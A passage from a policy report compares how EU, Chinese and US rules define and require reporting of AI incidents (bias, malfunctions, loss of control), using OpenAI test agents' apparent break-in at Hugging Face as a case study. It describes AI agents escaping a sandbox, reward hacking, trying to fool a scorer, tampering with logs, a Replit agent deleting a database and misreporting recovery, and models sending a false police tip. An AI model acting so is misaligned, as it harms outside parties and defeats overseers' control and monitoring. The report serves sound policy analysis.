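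That omission matters because the Code does treat loss of control as a danger in its own right elsewhere. It names four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories have to evaluate a model for these risks and send the AI Office a report on the model when they release it, so the Code deals with loss of control mainly before release. That makes sense for the worst scenarios, but the early warnings may come from a model still being tested, before any of the listed reportable harms has happened. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office, was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

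The Commission's power to fine these developers began on 2 August 2026. By October, Euronews had published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The first real use of Europe's incident rules therefore concerns frontier laboratories, as the rules for employers and banks do not yet apply.

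### How discrimination lost its place on the list

Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the Code. Their first draft, in November 2024, listed six types of systemic risk: large-scale discrimination, loss of control, cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and the use of models to automate AI research. The third draft, in March 2025, cut the compulsory list to four and moved discrimination to a second list of risks that companies might consider.

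Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. They considered it undemocratic for a code of practice to narrow a law that legislators had agreed on. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, also objected to the change.

Both sides could cite the Act. It defines a systemic risk as one with a large impact on the EU market, because of a model's reach or its negative effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition also refers to harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain", as a bias would in a model used by thousands of employers. Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, gives examples of systemic risks. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes the recital's opening, which covers major accidents,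 disruption of critical sectors and threats to public health and safety. The recital later mentions both harmful bias and problems of control.

The argument for the shorter list relies on another phrase in the definition, which requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Discrimination doesn't meet this requirement because less capable models can also discriminate. Amazon's models were primitive by today's standards and still marked down graduates of women's colleges. A model has to be highly capable, however, before it can help design a weapon or evade its operators. This reading of the law is reasonable, but it fits manipulation less well, which stayed on the list even though people have also manipulated others with much weaker tools.

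The final text was a compromise with the objectors. Signatories must consider five broad types of risk, including risk to fundamental rights, and non-discrimination appears among the examples. They then decide for themselves whether any of these risks is systemic for the model in question. A developer that concludes bias is not a systemic risk has no further duty under the Code to assess it as one. It has no such choice about loss of control, which it must assess.

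They have kept some influence over how the Act works. Uuk reports that on 16 November 2026 the Advisory Forum, which gives outside interests a role in implementing the Act, elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera as one of its two co-chairs. She is deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe.

Whether the Act merges bias, malfunctions and loss of control depends on which part applies to a company. The definition of a serious incident merges bias with malfunctions, as do the design requirements for high-risk systems, which the European Union's 2026 amendment describes as addressing bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor accuracy together. Under the reporting rules, many physical accidents go to other regulators. The Code lists loss of control separately, under a different authority, but a loss of control must still involve one of the listed events to be reportable.

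The 2026 amendment will bring the two tracks closer together. When a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products and critical infrastructure. If a frontier developer sold a hiring tool, the AI Office would receive reports of discrimination by the tool as well as reports about the underlying model, so it would need statisticians and equality lawyers as well as specialists in rogue agents.

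### China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is a useful comparison because its first version, from September 2024, put bias and loss of control under the same heading, "ethical" risks. It listed bias there as a social effect and elsewhere as a technical flaw of models. The loss-of-control risk was that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The framework is guidance from a national standards committee, TC260, and creates no duty to report anything.

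Version 2.0 of China's framework, from September 2025, sorts risks by whether they arise in the technology, in its use, or in the wider consequences of its use. Bias again appears both as a flaw in models and as a wider consequence, since AI may deepen existing prejudice. Loss of control is also among the wider ethical consequences, but the new version made preventing it one of the framework's governing principles as well, which it did not do for bias. The European Code had given loss of control a similar priority two months earlier, but that change took discrimination off the compulsory list, whereas China's framework kept both risks.

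## How do American states and regulators divide the three?

The United States has no general duty, like the one in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, to report AI failures. While bills are pending in Congress, state legislatures, one city and two federal agencies have written rules that each deal mainly with one kind of failure. California, New York and Illinois require reports when the most powerful models escape control and hurt people. Colorado and New York City regulate bias in decisions about individuals. The federal agencies that already supervised cars and medical devices handle malfunctions in those products.

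### One definition of loss of control in three states

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident", a term that covers the same four kinds of event as in the federal FRONTIER Act:

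1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

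The threshold for a catastrophic risk is again more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
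- evading the control of its developer or user.

Theft of weights and loss of control count only if they kill or injure at least one person. A catastrophe can count through property damage alone if the damage exceeds $1 billion. Deception is the only event that requires no harm, so it is the relevant one for the Hugging Face intrusion, which injured nobody.

SB 53 does not define "loss of control", but it requires developers to report it only if it injures someone. Few agents that disobey their operators injure anyone, so the vagueness matters less than it would in the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors left out the injury requirement. But the requirement produces odd results. If a model evaded its developer and did $900 million of damage to banks' computers, the developer would probably have nothing to report unless someone was hurt or the model had also deceived the developer.

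A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. The Act sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under the Act.

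New York's RAISE Act has the same four events and the same definition of catastrophic risk. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred or have enough facts to reasonably believe it has. They report to a new office, funded by large developers, in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines for large developers rise to $3 million after a first violation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

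Illinois became the third state to use this template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Developers there will have 72 hours to notify the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Illinois also requires independent audits, which would start in 2028 under an engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. That version would also forbid developers to make an auditor's pay depend on the result.

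Besides incident reports, the three states require large developers to send officials, by default every three months, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally. In California, developers' published safety frameworks must also cover the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. A summary could alert officials to a dangerous model before anyone is hurt, but it describes the developer's assessment and need not list particular events.

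### How California's law became so narrow

SB 53 replaced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener also wrote and the legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, to be able to shut their models down, and to hire outside auditors. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was injured.

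Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether a system operated in a high-risk environment or made critical decisions. He then asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to propose an alternative. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as near-term priorities, according to *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter.

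SB 53 at first dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Senator Scott Wiener added reporting duties in July 2025. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, gave "loss of model control" as an example of a reportable incident and did not mention injury, though a press release might leave out such a condition. Reports would have gone to the Attorney General. The final Act still has a wider definition of a critical safety incident in one place, its whistleblower chapter, which includes unauthorised access to model weights that damages property, even if it injures nobody. That chapter uses the term only to determine which employees it protects, so the wider definition does not extend the duty to report.

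Observers broadly agreed that SB 53 required less of developers than its predecessor, whether or not they approved. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* said that the bill replaced engineering mandates with standardised disclosure, which made the governor's approval more likely. Winshell (2025) reported in the San Francisco Public Press article *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law and that provisions on safety and liability had been removed.

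In return, the drafters got a statute that lets the state enforce what had been voluntary promises. Large developers must now publish a safety framework and can be fined for breaking it. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York soon used it as one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless California's text replaced it. She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, settled on a mixture of the two texts.

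New York's compromise removed a clause much like the one California had dropped. The original RAISE bill, in the New York State Senate's text, covered autonomous behaviour that no user had requested if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law covers such behaviour only if the model deceives its developer or the harm is serious enough. However, the compromise widened the law in another respect by lowering the casualty threshold to 50 deaths or serious injuries, from 100 in the earlier version, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

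Whether this was a good compromise depends partly on what the reports are for. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and adds that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The definition makes that harder. Officials could learn a great deal from a model that escaped its limits and was stopped in time, but they would have no right to a report unless the model had deceived its developer.

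Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, because the new law still selects models by computing power and so leaves out ordinary hiring software.

### Bias laws without incident reports

Colorado came closest to requiring an incident report for discrimination. Its 2024 law, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Users also had to assess the impact of each system and review the system every year. A company that discovered its system had discriminated would have had to inform the Attorney General within 90 days. The official summary includes no minimum number of victims, whereas the European Commission's draft guidance would require reports only of large-scale infringements.

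These duties never took effect. Legislators postponed them from February to 30 June 2026. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked the law's enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The legislature then passed a replacement, with one dissenting vote in the Senate and six in the House, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

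The replacement law imposes no duty of care and does not require impact assessments or reports of discrimination to the Attorney General, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law*. It mostly gives rights to individuals. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies from 1 January 2027 to software that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. A company must tell people that it uses such software. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the software's role. The person may then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

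Only the Attorney General can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before he takes action. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. But ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the Act voids contracts that would make a software vendor or its customer cover the other's liability for discrimination.

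Under this new law, a Colorado applicant whom Amazon's recruiting tool had marked down would have learned that software had scored her, if recruiters used the score. She would still have had no comparison with other applicants. If Amazon had found the pattern itself, the law would not have required it to tell the state.

New York City requires the missing comparison. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has obliged employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to publish an independent bias audit every year and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

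impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. As a rule of thumb, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish 0.75 and keep using the tool. The audits cover only race and gender, as *Null Compliance* points out, so they would not reveal bias against older or disabled applicants.

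Few employers have published audits or notices. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study in which students spent up to half an hour on the website of each of 267 employers with open jobs in the city. They found audits from 14 and notices from 12. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it does not apply if human managers play the predominant role in a decision, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes*. Employers judge this for themselves, and an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, is exempt or is violating the law.

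The published audits are a poor guide to the unpublished ones. Most audits in the student study stayed within the EEOC's rule of thumb, but employers with bad results have the most reason to keep them off their websites. Metaxa and colleagues (2025) gathered all 116 audits they knew to be public by early November 2024, and reported extensive difficulty finding them and extracting the data.

The city has done little to settle the question. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged its enforcement "ineffective" and its compliance reviews inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that among 32 companies, the city's consumer protection department had found one case of non-compliance and the state's auditors found 17 potential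 ones. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

### Malfunctions in cars and medical devices

The rules on malfunctions are much better established, because they are written for particular products rather than for the technology. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and the more advanced kinds of driver assistance. Under the 2025 version of the order, companies must report a crash only if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it. They have five days to do so if someone was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was struck, or an airbag went off. For automated driving systems, companies must also file a monthly report of lesser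 crashes with more than $1,000 of expected property damage.

A company does not have to decide whether its software was at fault before it reports a crash, which avoids much of the delay and argument that a legal test of causation can lead to. A company would now have to report a crash like the one that killed Elaine Herzberg to NHTSA, the federal regulator, within five days, whether the cause was the software, the distracted operator or both. NHTSA publishes the data, but companies can ask it to withhold some fields, including the written account of the crash.

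The order also lets the agency punish incomplete reports. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

Medical device makers have reported failures to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for decades, under a regulation that also covers devices containing AI. A manufacturer must report within 30 days of receiving information that reasonably suggests a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The deadline is five working days when the manufacturer has to act urgently to protect public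 health. The FDA publishes the reports in a searchable database.

Unlike the EU's definition of a serious incident and SB 53, this rule covers near misses caused by ordinary malfunctions. For example, if software misses a tumour but a radiologist spots it in time, the manufacturer must report the error when a repeat would be likely to seriously injure a patient.

The device rules are less suited to bias. If a diagnostic program missed more cancers in dark-skinned patients, each report would describe one missed cancer and might not mention the patient's skin colour. Colorado's new law would not help, because it exempts medical devices under the FDA's oversight. Europe, by contrast, keeps discrimination by such devices under the AI Act.

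### The events in between

| Rule | Trigger | Threshold | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Injury, catastrophe, or deception that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential; annual summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Confidential; annual summary from 2028 |
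| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The same | 72 hours | Emergency agency and Attorney General | Confidential; annual summary from 2029 in the engrossed bill |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Adverse decision that software materially influenced | One person | 30 days | The person affected | Private |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Use of a covered hiring tool | No minimum level of bias | Yearly | The public and candidates | Employer's website |
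| NHTSA crash order | Crash with the system recently on | Serious crash, or over $1,000 of damage for automated driving | 5 days, or monthly | NHTSA | Public, with some fields withheld |
| FDA device rules | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | One event | 30 days, or 5 working days | FDA | Public database |

None of these rules covers a general-purpose agent that destroys a company's data. When Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, nobody was injured and the loss was far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold. The agent also generated a false message about whether he could recover the data, but SB 53 covers deception of the frontier developer, and Lemkin was a customer. Colorado's law does not apply because the agent was not deciding anyone's access to a job or a loan, and the rules for vehicles and medical devices do not apply because it was neither.

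Other laws might apply to a larger loss. A publicly traded company has to disclose a material cybersecurity incident to investors, and an agent's unauthorised deletion of the company's records could qualify. However, that duty falls on the victim, which does not have to tell investors which model was responsible or whether the model had done the same thing elsewhere.

An AI error that physically injures someone may also go unreported. If a user took a dangerous dose of medicine because a general chatbot gave the wrong amount, the error would be an ordinary malfunction, not a loss of control. SB 53 would not cover an isolated poisoning, and the FDA's rules would apply only if the chatbot counted as a medical device, which its developer would usually deny.

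The gap is widest for damage to property. A crash in which a driverless car does $1,500 of damage to a parked van goes into a monthly federal report, but a developer whose AI agent destroyed records worth hundreds of millions of dollars would not have to tell any of the officials in the table.

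## Which rules applied when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody was injured, and both companies publicly described the event within days. Few AI failures are this alarming and this well documented, so this one is a good test of the definitions.

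Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but not whose it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a released product, and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, so it had switched off safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. It had not told them to attack a real company, but they broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to the test.

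A legal reporting deadline that runs from "discovery" could plausibly have started on more than one of the dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of this. Agents compromised Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

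### California's threshold

Of the three state laws on frontier models, only California's SB 53 was in force in July. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident, including loss of control, require injuries or catastrophic damage, so they could not apply. Whether OpenAI had lost control of its models therefore did not matter under SB 53.

The remaining provision covers deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found all three of its elements uncertain: deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, a setting other than a test designed to elicit the deception, and "materially increased catastrophic risk".

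When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the evidence of deception was thin. The agents had bypassed restrictions and used stolen information, but they may just have tried every available way to solve the task, and no public evidence showed whether they had hidden their efforts. In late August, the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research published better evidence from an independent investigation, summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting it. They also tried to tamper with logs. The scorer may not count as a control, since it grades the models and doesn't restrain them. Logs are more clearly a form of monitoring, and the evidence for the first element now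 looks fairly strong.

The second element excludes only tests designed to produce the deceptive behaviour in question, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena thought the element was arguably met. Their reading fits the text better than that of KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

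The third element is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that almost any gain in capability raises the possible consequences of an agent's actions, and that an event with limited financial harm and no injuries is far less severe than mass casualties. However, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the break-in involved both at a much smaller scale. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents without proper safeguards can take dangerous actions that no human directed. A regulator could quote that statement, but would still have to explain how one break-in demonstrates a greater risk of a catastrophe.

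California officials decided that the hack did not have to be reported. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The findings about the logs, which were the best evidence of deception, did not become public until more than two weeks later. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every security incident at an AI company. Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (30 November 2026) that no breakout so far had clearly met the threshold in the state laws.

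A mandatory report might have added little anyway. Arnold and Llerena note that state law requires little more than the date and a brief summary, and OpenAI volunteered far more than that. But OpenAI also limited what the outside investigators examined. It chose the period they covered, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, was still an open question. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation.

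Senator Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He may be right, but the bill also required a demonstrable increase in risk, so OpenAI's lawyers could have raised much the same dispute over what one break-in demonstrates. The bill would probably have contributed more by requiring outside audits, whether or not OpenAI invited the auditors.

### Reported in Europe, but was it reportable?

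OpenAI notified the European Commission's AI Office of the break-in, but it is unclear whether the company had to. Bastians and Herbosch think it did, though they doubt that companies will have to report later incidents. Fischer and Presta are less sure that OpenAI had to report even this one, because the break-in arguably caused none of the four harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

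The case for a duty to report is stronger under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed and whose list of incidents includes serious cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission has said serious incidents include such breaches, but that its guidance is not binding. If the duty depends on this entry in the Code, a model's escape from its limits that didn't breach anyone's security could fall outside both the Act's list and the Code's, and so might not be reportable even if it were just as informative as this one.

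Another argument is that the Act did not apply at all. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, thinks the event probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market. DIGITAL SME, a European association of small technology firms, stresses that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe and that OpenAI therefore had duties under the Act.

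Each argument applies to a different model. According to OpenAI, agents running on the unreleased prototype carried out the main break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol agents had a smaller part, reproducing one of the attacks and copying some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Because GPT-5.6 Sol has been released, it gives the AI Office a firmer basis for applying the Act than the prototype does. The office would not have that basis in a later incident that involved only a prototype, and laboratories usually run their most capable models internally before releasing them.

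OpenAI seems to read the duty narrowly. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about an episode that independent researchers made public, involving the online software registry RubyGems. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company had also not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. OpenAI said that in the RubyGems episode its agents had performed harmless tasks and retrieved public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right, the episode was probably not a serious incident under any reading of the duty, but the AI Office would need details from OpenAI to check.

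In early December, a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the replies. Some accounts overstate how far enforcement has gone. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, and Euronews also described an investigation in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the companies may have failed to assess risks properly during internal research. A case on that basis could lead to a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales without anyone deciding whether the break-in was a "serious incident".

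### Four names for one event

Hugging Face treated the event as an intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Once it knew, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same thing, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". Intent also matters legally, because the main American hacking statute requires intentional access. Fischer and Presta see no clearly responsible party when an AI system acts by itself.

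In July, OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". By August it was writing mainly about misalignment, meaning that the models' actions conflicted with the goals of their tasks. It named reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend, as a main cause.

The details in OpenAI's August account support that description. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident. Many agents already had the answer they needed but continued the attack because the published version of the test also checked how a model had found it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores. One agent's reasoning log included the words "This is arguably unauthorized". A log like this is better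 evidence than the explanation Replit's agent gave afterwards, although it may not fully record why the model acted.

Calvin instead spoke of "loss-of-control incidents". That is wrong under the narrow definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. OpenAI could stop the test runs once it noticed the problem, and nobody has shown that regaining control was extremely costly. The European Code's definition fits better, because nobody was reliably directing the agents for about a week, though OpenAI could still shut them down. The definition in *The Missing Boundary* fits easily, since the agents took unauthorised actions that changed an outside system before any safeguard stopped them. On the severity scale of Stix and colleagues, the limited damage makes the incident a "deviation", the lowest level.

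"Malfunction" is defensible too, because OpenAI had built a test to measure skill at a defined kind of task and the agents did something else. But the term omits that they broke into another company's systems, and it could equally describe a crashed server. "Security breach" describes what happened to Hugging Face but doesn't explain why an AI laboratory's test was the source.

The same disagreement appears in the incident databases. Besides the five entries mentioned above, the OECD's monitor has at least two more for the same event. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) dates from 20 July, before OpenAI came forward, and describes a security breach that harmed property. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) attributes the hack to "direct misuse and malfunction" and dates it to 22 July, 11 days after the agents compromised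 Hugging Face's servers and a day after OpenAI's announcement. The rationale in the OECD's entry of 21 July mentions "a failure in control and containment", but none of the entry's labels records that.

The AI Incident Database dates the incident more carefully, placing it on 11 July and noting that its editor inferred the date from Hugging Face's account. Its record lists OpenAI as developer, deployer and victim, which is fair because the agents also took over part of OpenAI's own research systems. It lists Hugging Face's infrastructure among the "implicated AI systems", although that infrastructure was the target. The database gives Anthropic's later test incidents separate numbers, whereas the OECD's monitor combined them with OpenAI's in August.

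### What other companies disclosed

Anthropic and Meta announced similar breakouts days after OpenAI did. The AI Incident Database records that in one of Anthropic's cases, a research model could not reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack. It scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet, gained unauthorised access to a real company's application, and then stopped after recognising that the system was real.

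Later disclosures were stranger, and some involved no hacking at all. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts two that Anthropic made in October:

- A model had to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website. In May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.
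- A model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and they criticised the delay.

Neither the visa forms nor the false tip would be a critical safety incident in California unless the model had also deceived Anthropic in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. The visa forms did no evident harm. The false tip might have put an innocent person under suspicion if police had acted on it, and the harm to that person would have been much the same whether the cause was a malfunction or a loss of control.

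Developers were slow to disclose other incidents as well. One of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox, for which it later apologised. Google took nearly two months to say publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The victims and the degree of harm differed, but in each case the developer decided when outsiders would find out.

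### OpenAI's proposal and the federal response

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information.

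Because OpenAI's definition of a serious incident includes the word "could", an incident can qualify before anyone is injured. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly have qualified. The visa applications probably would not, since the model submitted a public form and there is no sign that it obtained confidential information. Read literally, the definition would also exclude an agent that took over only its own developer's computers, because there would be no third party. OpenAI's agents did that to one of its research clusters on 19 July. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of internal systems, but its definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, which had just embarrassed the company.

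The federal government went further in October, at least on paper. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must report such incidents at once and promptly repair any damage. At its first formal meeting, the force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, three agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents.

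Hoefer's account of those practices contains the clearest official definition so far. A "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The source of a control incident is an AI system, and the target of a cybersecurity incident is a computer system or its information, so one event can be both, as happened at Hugging Face.

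The definition excludes cases where somebody else is the primary cause, for example by hiding instructions in text that an agent will read. This separates loss of control from misuse. The practices also define a control near miss, an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If OpenAI had applied the practices in the spring, the unauthorised internet access that staff saw in late May would probably have counted as a control incident, more than six weeks before the break-in.

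However, these practices are voluntary. The task force used the word "must", but Fischer and Presta found at the end of November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The practices also mainly cover training and evaluation, rather than released products such as the Replit agent that deleted a customer's database. They don't address bias, which an employer's hiring tool can produce while following every instruction.

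### Merged categories or a high threshold?

| Definition | Does the break-in qualify? | The deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, first three events | No | No injury or catastrophic damage |
| SB 53, deception | Doubtful | Whether it demonstrates greater catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act, four harms | Doubtful | Limited harm |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably | A serious cybersecurity breach |
| OpenAI's proposed wording for SB 53 | Yes | A third party's security and confidential information |
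| Federal practices, October 2026 | Yes | No outside harm needed |

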